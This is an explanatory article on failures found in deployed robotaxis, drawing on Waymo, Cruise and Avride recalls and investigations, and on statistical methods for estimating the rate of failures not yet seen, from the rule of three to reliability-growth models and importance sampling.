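Real fleets also move onto new roads and change their software, which adds new ways to fail. For example, after Waymo expanded onto freeways, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entry into active construction zones, and that the company suspended freeway rides in every city. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't count such failures, because it leaves out freeways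 and because a car that drives among road workers without touching anything has not had a crash. Recalls and investigations are better sources for failures of this kind.

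## Faults found in driverless cars after release

When a robotaxi company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, US law requires it to file a recall report with NHTSA. The report describes the fault, how the company learned of it and the planned remedy. The remedy is usually a software update or a ban on certain roads, so the cars rarely have to go to a garage. Each recall records at least one failure mode that the developer's analysis and testing missed, even if it hurt nobody. Recalls therefore provide some evidence of how fast new failure modes appear.

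### Waymo's eight recalls

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* covers the June 2026 recall, and Waymo filed two more that November. The grades of surprise in the last column are inferences from public accounts, because the recall reports do not include Waymo's hazard analyses. Grade 1 means the fault was never thought of, 2 that it was foreseeable but not looked for, 3 that it was thought of but dismissed, and 4 that it was known and wrongly believed fixed.

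| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Trigger | Harm reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Mispredicted the path of a pickup behind a tow truck | Two cars hit the same pickup within minutes | Vehicle damage | 1 or 2 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Failed to avoid a utility pole in an alley | One collision | Vehicle damage | 2 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Drove into gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions since 2022 | No injuries | 2 |
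| December 2025 | 3,067 | Slowed or stopped for school buses, then passed them too soon | Waymo's monitoring, then tickets and video | 12 tickets, no collisions | 2, then probably 4 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water on faster roads but did not stop | One empty car entered a flooded road | No injuries | 3 |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | 13 entries on three days | None | 2 and 3 |
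| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | 11 incidents | None | 4 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of the officer who had stopped them | One collision | Vehicle damage | 2 |

Only the first fault might belong in grade 1. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so that it stuck out across two lanes, and Waymo's software misjudged where it would go. The other seven involve things any driving instructor would mention, such as gates, floods and police officers. Waymo's engineers must have thought of them in general terms but, as happens with learned components, they missed particular circumstances, such as a pole that stands level with the road in an alley without a kerb.

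The collisions with gates and chains went on for two years. Waymo may not have expected the first collision with a gate, but it must have known about the problem by the sixteenth. Hawkins reports in *Waymo's robotaxis are under investigation for crashes and traffic law violations* that NHTSA began looking into dozens of incidents a year before Waymo filed that recall.

Flooding is the clearest case of a hazard that the designers knew about but underrated. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. The same day, Waymo narrowed its operating limits to keep cars off such roads when flooding was likely. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. The new limits may not have been narrow enough, since CBS News' *California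 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

The fault in how Waymo's cars respond to police officers directing traffic came to light on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's filing, an officer stopped the car, and crossing vehicles then briefly hid the officer. The car drove into the intersection and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of what is probably the same collision, which happened in Austin at 8 mph and injured no one. A test in which the officer stayed in view would not have exposed the fault.

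### How the cars came to pass school buses

US drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how its cars stopped for such buses and then set off again too soon.

1. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses.
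2. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September.
3. A car with this release slowed or stopped for a school bus, as it should.
4. While it was yielding, the new predictions sometimes led it to calculate that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
5. It drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

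The courtesy feature had not caused this behaviour before August, and the new prediction method was not specific to school buses, so an engineer who checked either one alone could easily have found nothing wrong. An STPA of the whole car should contain the entry "moves off too early beside a loading bus", but the analysts would have had to revisit it after a change to a different part of the software. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses through the new release would probably have exposed the fault without anyone predicting it, which is the reason for grade 2.

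Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a stopped school bus before the bus had retracted its arm. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and identified the cause. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The repaired software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

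Waymo knew of 12 tickets related to the fault and no collisions, but Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from Austin's school district about a Waymo that drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road".

### What happened after the repair

Austin's schools had documented 19 incidents by 20 November, at least five of them after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a copy of a report in The Verge. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the update took 12 days to reach every car and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. That delay is less likely to explain later incidents. The district reported another on 1 December, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigators, describes one on 12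 January 2026.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and that a query is not a finding against the company.

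The repair did not end the behaviour, since a majority of the incidents came after it, but it may have prevented most of those that would otherwise have occurred. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the following year had roughly 35 weeks of school. With a constant fleet and equally thorough reporting, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair if it had changed nothing, and 56% if it had cut the weekly rate by two-thirds. A larger fleet or more thorough reporting after the repair would raise both percentages.

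Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no tickets since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but tickets don't capture every case of the fault, as the first known case did not produce one.

The later incidents may not have had the original cause. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregator's summary, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that summary is accurate, this was a different kind of failure, and better software for yielding to buses would not have helped. NHTSA intends to establish the causes. Until it does, grade 4 is the most likely description of the later incidents as a group, because Waymo believed that the problem was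 fixed, but the grade may not fit every incident.

### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It already had reason to worry about roadworks. TechYes' *Phoenix waymo car pulled over traffic stop oncoming lane police* reports that in June 2024 a Phoenix police officer stopped a Waymo car that had driven into oncoming lanes, apparently because construction signs had confused it.

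Waymo describes two forms of the freeway faults in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Some failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. Failing to recognise the zone fits grade 2. Giving priority to other hazards fits grade 3, because the software accounted for the closed lane but gave it too little weight.

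Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

The autumn incidents led to the second freeway recall. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports Waymo's count of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The eight presumably include the three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to get round Highway Patrol cars that were making a "traffic break". In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that patrol cars do this by weaving slowly across every lane with their lights on, holding traffic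 back so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to situations such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

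Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson who calls the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology.

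An event that happened 11 times in 40 days, on roads where lane closures are routine, is hard to accept as "unusual". But the DMV has not shown that the June update made no difference. To show that, it would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after the update and how many they handled correctly, and Waymo has not published those numbers.

The regulator could justify the ban without any collisions. Waymo's cars kept entering places where people work on foot after a repair meant to prevent this, which was good evidence that the company did not yet understand the fault. The lack of collisions is weak reassurance, because 24 known entries are too few to rule out a serious collision soon. If a car hit somebody in one entry out of 20 on average, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no collisions in 24 entries.

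### One software version in thousands of cars

Robotaxis with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake such as misreading a row of cones, whereas a human driver may correctly read cones that the previous driver misread. In each of its recall reports since December 2025 that NHTSA has published in full, Waymo said that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area, so the 13 entries behind the June recall are closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to 13.

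In December 2025, a fire caused a power cut that put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stalled at the dark intersections. HeadTopics reports that they blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and their requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution when one light fails, but it caused the blockage when hundreds failed together because every car relied on the same small group of workers.

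An average failure rate does not show whether cars fail separately or all at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls independently about once every 1,000 days, roughly one car stalls each day, and a single recovery crew can collect it. If the cars instead stall only during a citywide power cut, which happens once every 1,000 days and stops them all, the average is still one a day, but the crew faces 1,000 stranded cars on one evening, with ambulances stuck behind them.

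Shared software also makes repairs quick, but a mistaken repair spreads just as quickly. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars for the school-bus fault in 12 days. Retraining 3,000 human drivers would take far longer and work less consistently.

### Harm after the first impact

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in Koopman and Widen's account belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and hit the woman in San Francisco in October 2023. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and followed its rule for such collisions, which was to pull over and clear the lane. The car moved about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after a similar crash. California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation before the recall.

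The rule to pull over after a minor bump was a safety feature, meant to protect other traffic. It did harm because the car applied it without determining where the woman was. In two Waymo faults, the cars also followed a reasonable rule when another should have taken precedence. In the school-bus fault, a rule for keeping out of the way overrode the need to stay still. In part of the construction-zone fault, avoiding other hazards took priority over staying out of a closed lane.

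Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, three to 27 such collisions would occur over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. The range is wide because seeing a failure once gives little information about how often it happens.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica while braking from 17 mph. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. The Waymo car therefore pulled over as the Cruise car had, but only after the child was clear of it. NHTSA is investigating the crash.

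### A smaller developer's recall

The Machine Record summarises an NHTSA inquiry into Avride, which tests robotaxis in Dallas and Austin. The inquiry opened in May 2026 after 16 crashes, one of which involved a minor injury. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA thought the pattern might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. In August it recalled 223 vehicles and promised to update them all by the end of the month.

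Every developer tests whether its cars can change lanes safely, whereas Waymo's recent recalls mostly concern situations that cars meet less often. This contrast is consistent with developers fixing common faults first and being left with rarer ones. It does not show that Avride's cars are more dangerous per mile, because there is no comparable mileage and the monitors may have prevented other crashes. Only the Waymo faults provide much evidence of what remains after a large amount of driverless use.

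Avride's recall also covers less than the inquiry did. It concerns software that might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. It does not clearly include failing to stop for a vehicle ahead or hitting a stationary object, so at least one of the behaviours that worried NHTSA may not be covered by any recall.

### Why recalls miscount failure modes

Many failures never lead to a recall. None of Waymo's eight recalls addressed the San Francisco power cut. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got in and drove the car away. Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos since July 2024. Some complaints may be trivial or describe the same fault, but eight recalls nationwide could hardly account for all the problems behind them.

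A company can also repair a fault in a routine update before anyone outside notices it. Waymo began updating its cars for the traffic-control fault in mid-September 2026 and finished on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall and six months after the collision. The public record is better for faults that outsiders can see. A car that misjudges a gap on an empty street leaves evidence only in the company's data, but school districts had video of cars passing their buses, and thousands of people watched a clip of the car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol.

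A single recall may cover several failure modes. The June recall covered cars that missed a closed ramp and cars that drove between cones, and these problems may need different repairs. The June and November freeway recalls may also partly cover the same fault, which Waymo failed to fix the first time. If so, counting them as two faults would overstate the number of new faults, though Waymo's testing would still have failed twice.

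Adding up the vehicles in each recall overstates how many cars were affected, because most of them were recalled more than once. The eight recalls total 22,033 vehicles, nearly five times the 4,488 in the latest ones. The recalls grew from 444 to 4,488 vehicles mainly because the fleet grew.

The decision to file a recall also depends on people's judgement. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall after one empty car entered the water, but it decided on the recall for gates and chains only after 16 collisions. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, it considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. A more cautious board would file more recalls for the same cars, and a reader who looked only at the total would mistake its caution for worse engineering.

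Waymo has said it would welcome further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. There is a reasonable case for this, since under the present system a "recall" can cover cars that have already been repaired. But if NHTSA changes what companies must file, the number of recalls will change even if the number of faults stays the same.

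## Estimating the rate of failures not yet seen

A recall can describe only a fault that has already appeared. To judge the remaining danger, engineers have to estimate the rate of failures not yet seen, and every method for doing this depends on how closely future use resembles past use.

### The operational profile

A demand is one situation to which a system must respond correctly, such as a red light or a chain across the entrance to a car park. The operational profile gives the probability of each demand in use. If p(d) is the probability that the next demand is d, and f(d) is 1 when the system fails on d and 0 when it copes, then

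probability of failure on the next demand = sum over all d of p(d) × f(d)

Where chance affects the outcome, through sensor noise for example, f(d) can be a fraction.

Suppose a driverless car fails on only two kinds of demand. One is a chain across an entrance, which makes up one demand in 2 million, and the other is a traffic officer hidden by a passing van, which makes up one in 5 million. The car's failure probability is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 per million demands. In a city where chains are ten times as common, the same car and software would have a failure probability of 5.2 per million.

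Waymo's published crash rates vary considerably by city. Its cars had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The overall rate of 0.67 is an average weighted by the miles driven in each city. If the cars had driven all 271 million miles at the Los Angeles rate, they would have had about 233 injury crashes instead of 183. Local human drivers probably account for some of the difference between cities, because they cause many of the crashes.

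Road testing reveals f(d) only for the demands that occur during the test. Failures not yet seen are the remaining terms in the sum, and a record without failures limits how large their total can be.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

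(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Under this approximation, known as the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and, as far as published accounts show, without causing a death. Three divided by 271 million is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the 2025 rate for all US driving, which NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts at 1.10. A clean record of this length is therefore only just enough to rule out a rate above the national average.

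The two figures measure different things, though. The US rate includes every death, whoever was at fault, whereas the Waymo bound covers only deaths its cars caused. The US rate also includes freeways and rural roads. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, points out that Waymo has mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, adds that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt.

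Counting deaths regardless of fault removes one of these differences but leaves very few events. In January 2026, when Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman calculated that its death rate was higher than the average American driver's, at one per 64 million miles against one per 80 million. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with no further deaths, so its rate had fallen to one per 136 million, below the average driver's. With only two events over that distance, the plausible range is 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is too wide to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than the average driver's.

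Raifman's method also favours human drivers. A fatal collision between two ordinary cars adds one death to the national total, but the national mileage includes both cars' miles. A robotaxi company counts every fatal crash involving its cars, but only its own cars' miles.

### Was the car at fault?

The rule of three applies only when the count is zero, so it matters whether the Waymo was at fault in each crash. Waymo does not publish findings on fault because it regards fault as a legal question. In the San Francisco crash of January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included the Waymo, according to police cited by Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area. In the Arizona crash, the motorcycle ran into the back of the Waymo and another car then hit it. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* cites a columnist who called the Waymo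 "apparently not at fault", but he had once advised the company.

The same article examines 45 crashes from 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Driving mistakes played a part in 41, and the reviewer blamed other drivers mostly or entirely for 37 of those. This makes it plausible that other people caused both deaths, but the reviewer had to rely largely on Waymo's own descriptions.

A single finding of fault would raise the upper bound considerably, because with one death instead of none, the numerator in the rule rises from 3 to about 4.7. If investigators found the Waymo at fault in the Dallas death of August 2026, when the fleet had probably driven about 300 million miles, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 per 100 million miles.

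The rule assumes that p stays constant, but software updates can change it. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. At four million miles a week, a version that had run for eight weeks without a death would have an upper bound of 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the US average. This bound is too high if most of the software is unchanged, though pooling the miles driven by every version would give one that is too low.

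### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. It uses the formula behind the rule of three, C = 1 − R^n, where C is the level of confidence, R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure and n is the number of miles. Its benchmark is the 2013 death rate with human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows the paper's results and how long Waymo would take to drive each distance at its 2026 pace of four million miles a week.

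| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 16 months |
| The death rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 5 billion | 24 years |
| The death rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 42 years |

The last distance is so long because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events observed. To estimate the death rate within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². Safer cars have to drive farther before that many deaths occur.

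Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo now covers that distance in a little over two days and has almost reached the 275 million miles in the first row. But it accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so the evidence came after the public had accepted the risk.

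The 5-billion-mile figure applies to a car only slightly safer than human drivers. A fleet whose true death rate was a fifth of the human rate would have about an 87% chance of demonstrating an advantage within 580 million miles. Zipper reports that Koopman estimates a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to compare those rates.

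### The limit on proving ultra-high reliability

In 1993, the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a more general conclusion about a system that has run for a time T without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t).

The chance of a second failure-free period as long as the first is therefore only one half. By this reasoning, Waymo's cars have an even chance of driving another 271 million miles without causing a death, and about a 9% chance of driving ten times that distance without causing one. Engineers would need to see an aircraft's software run for a billion hours without a catastrophic failure before they could give it even odds of doing so again.

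Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a system this reliable might exist, but argued that nobody could know this in advance from testing. They also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process or redundant versions of a program, and found that none could close so large a gap, because nobody could say how much confidence each one justified.

### The conservative Bayesian reply

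The even odds follow from starting with no opinion, but nobody puts a car on the road without some reason to think it safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, including Strigini, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, a method that draws on prior knowledge while guarding against optimism.

Engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that the death rate is at most some very low target. Many beliefs about the exact rate would fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. If no deaths have occurred, it assigns the 90% to a rate exactly at the target and the other 10% to a rate barely above the acceptable limit, where an unsafe car would be most likely to produce a clean record by luck.

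The following distances use this method with a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a target 100 times lower.

| Confidence, before any driving, that the car meets the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is within the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) likewise contrasts 69 million miles with RAND's 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence, and 90% confidence in a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate is a very strong belief to hold before the car has driven anywhere. Much of the support for it would have to come from hazard analysis, which misses unanticipated failures, as it did when Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond to its trim software.

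Once deaths occur, the conservative method can require more driving than RAND's. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a fleet with 43 deaths, the number expected over RAND's 5 billion miles at a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. It finds the required mileage prohibitive under every approach it compares. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, one of the researchers behind the reply accepts that "strong claims remain hard to prove". Littlewood and Strigini's limit therefore still holds for very demanding targets. For a target near the human death rate, prior evidence can reduce the driving needed, provided that it really is good.

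### The chance that the next failure is new

Engineers can use a list of past incidents to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. Biologists use the same method to estimate what fraction of the animals they have yet to catch belong to species they have not yet seen.

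Suppose that a fleet of warehouse robots has had ten incidents:

| Kind of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Braked hard on a glossy floor | 4 |
| Rolled down a ramp | 3 |
| Did not detect a crouching packer | 1 |
| Dropped a shelf in a doorway | 1 |
| Stopped in low sun | 1 |

Three kinds appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 3/10, or 30%. If each incident is compared with the other nine, only those three have no match. If the robots have 20 incidents per 100,000 hours, about 6 of them should be of a new kind.

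Ten incidents give only a rough estimate. Even treated as a simple proportion, the 30% has a plausible range of 7% to 65%. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the incidents. If one of the four hard stops happened on wet tiles and the other three on polished concrete, an engineer who separated them by floor surface would count four kinds of failure seen only once, instead of three, and get 40%.

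Repairs cause a more serious problem, because the estimate assumes that old failures can recur at their previous rate. Waymo's recalls up to June 2026 involved roughly 44 reported incidents, and three of the six faults had each appeared only once. The formula gives a 7% chance that the next incident will involve a new fault. But Waymo had tried to repair the faults that produced most of the 44, so the true figure should be much higher. If a fleet's makers permanently repaired every fault after its first appearance, every failure would be new. The estimate would correctly be 100%, but it could not be used to predict how soon the next failure would come.

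### Reliability growth

Reliability-growth models estimate how quickly failures become rarer as engineers repair them. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that when he plotted the cumulative failure rate of several machines against their operating time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. Larry Crow later turned this into a statistical model for the US Army. The expected number of failures after exposure t is

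N(t) = a × t^b

Here a sets the scale and b describes the trend. Failures arrive at a constant rate if b is 1, become rarer if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. The rate at any moment is b × N(t)/t, or b times the average rate so far.

Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, which are occasions when a human test driver took over. Disengagements provide far more data than recalls, but they also reflect how cautious the drivers were.

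The fit below is a rough, unpublished calculation from public figures, using Waymo's first six recalls. It places each recall in the middle of its month and assumes that mileage grew at a constant percentage rate between the published totals. IIHS gives about 39 million miles for 2024 and a cumulative total of about 50 million by the end of that year, which implies about 11 million at the start. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.1 million miles up to October 2023, which is consistent with that figure. Later totals are 96 million for June 2025 and, by Waymo's count, 171 million for December 2025. Waymo (2026) gives 220 million for March 2026.

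| Recall | Estimated driverless miles when filed |
|---|---|
| February 2024, towed pickup | 13 million |
| June 2024, utility pole | 22 million |
| May 2025, gates and chains | 82 million |
| December 2025, school buses | 163 million |
| May 2026, flooded roads | 244 million |
| June 2026, freeway construction zones | 262 million |

The standard estimate of b is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(T/t), where T is the total exposure and t is the exposure at each event. With T at 271 million miles, the six logarithms add up to 7.4, so b is 6/7.4, or 0.81. The average rate was 2.2 recalls per 100 million miles, and the fitted rate at the end of June was 1.8. At four million miles a week, that is one recall every 14 weeks.

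The 95% interval for b runs from 0.30 to 1.58, so the data are consistent with rapid improvement, no change or deterioration. Errors in the early mileage matter little, since moving both 2024 recalls by two million miles in either direction changes b by less than 0.03. The choice of date matters much more. Waymo's cars had been hitting gates and chains since 2022, and moving the recall for those collisions back to about one million miles lowers b to 0.5.

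The recalls of November 2026 provide a small test of the model. If Waymo drove another 80 million miles between the end of June and mid-November, the model predicts 1.4 recalls for that period, and Waymo filed two. If the model were right, there would be two or more recalls about 41% of the time, so this result is little evidence for or against it. One of the two recalls may also cover part of the June fault again.

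The model assumes a stable operational profile, which Waymo did not have. Phoenix accounted for 40% of its driverless miles up to the end of 2025 but about a quarter of those in the first half of 2026. Waymo also started driving on freeways. Excluding the June recall, which concerned freeways, lowers b to 0.68. On that reading, the cars were improving on familiar streets, and the new faults came from expanding to other roads.

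A better model would start a separate count of miles for each new city or type of road, but six recalls are far too few to fit one. The fit suggests only that new faults serious enough for a recall were still appearing at roughly one or two per 100 million miles, with no clear sign that they were about to stop.

### Heavy tails

Whether repairs will eventually make a fleet safe depends on how its remaining risk is divided among hazards. Koopman and Widen warn that the distribution may be heavy-tailed, with many hazards that each arise very rarely. The invented fleets below start with the same rate of dangerous events, and their engineers permanently repair every fault they see.

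| | A few common hazards | A heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Dangerous events per million miles at launch | 1 | 1 |
| Hazards seen after 100 million miles | 10 | About 100 |
| Dangerous events per million miles after repairs | Almost 0 | 0.99 |

The second fleet's engineers have repaired ten times as many faults but removed only 1% of the danger. Almost all of the fleet's incidents would be of a kind seen only once, so a Good–Turing estimate would be close to 100%. New kinds would keep appearing at a nearly constant rate, so b would be close to 1. Waymo's recalls do not rule this out, since the interval for b includes 1.

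A rare hazard can look ordinary. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or disengage are routine for people. As with Waymo's gates and floods, the rare part may be the particular combination of details that makes a learned component fail, and there can be a great many such combinations.

The heavy tail would matter less if one general response covered many hazards. A car that slows down whenever its uncertainty is high does not need a separate rule for each strange object. Koopman and Widen accept that technical approaches might achieve acceptable safety despite a heavy tail, but they expect some risk to remain after release. They therefore stress continuous monitoring and correction, as required by UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products.

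General responses to unfamiliar situations, such as stopping, can also fail. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, although it was not approved for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to get round it and collided with a pickup, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Stopping is sensible in most unfamiliar situations but dangerous just beyond a freeway ramp. The crash would not count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because nothing touched the Waymo.

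### Searching for failures in simulation

If dangerous demands are rare on the road, engineers can make them common in a simulator. Importance sampling is one way to do this without distorting the estimated failure rate. The simulator draws demands from a distribution q(d) that favours dangerous ones. To correct for this, engineers multiply each failure by p(d)/q(d), where p(d) is the probability of that demand on the road.

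Suppose one lane change in 100,000 leaves a dangerously short gap in front of the car, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases and no others. Its crash rate is one per million lane changes, so ordinary random simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce 50 crashes. If the simulator makes half of all lane changes dangerous, 1,000 runs produce about 50 crashes. Dangerous lane changes are then 50,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash is counted as 1/50,000 of a crash. The estimated rate is 50 × 1/50,000 ÷ 1,000, which is the correct one per million.

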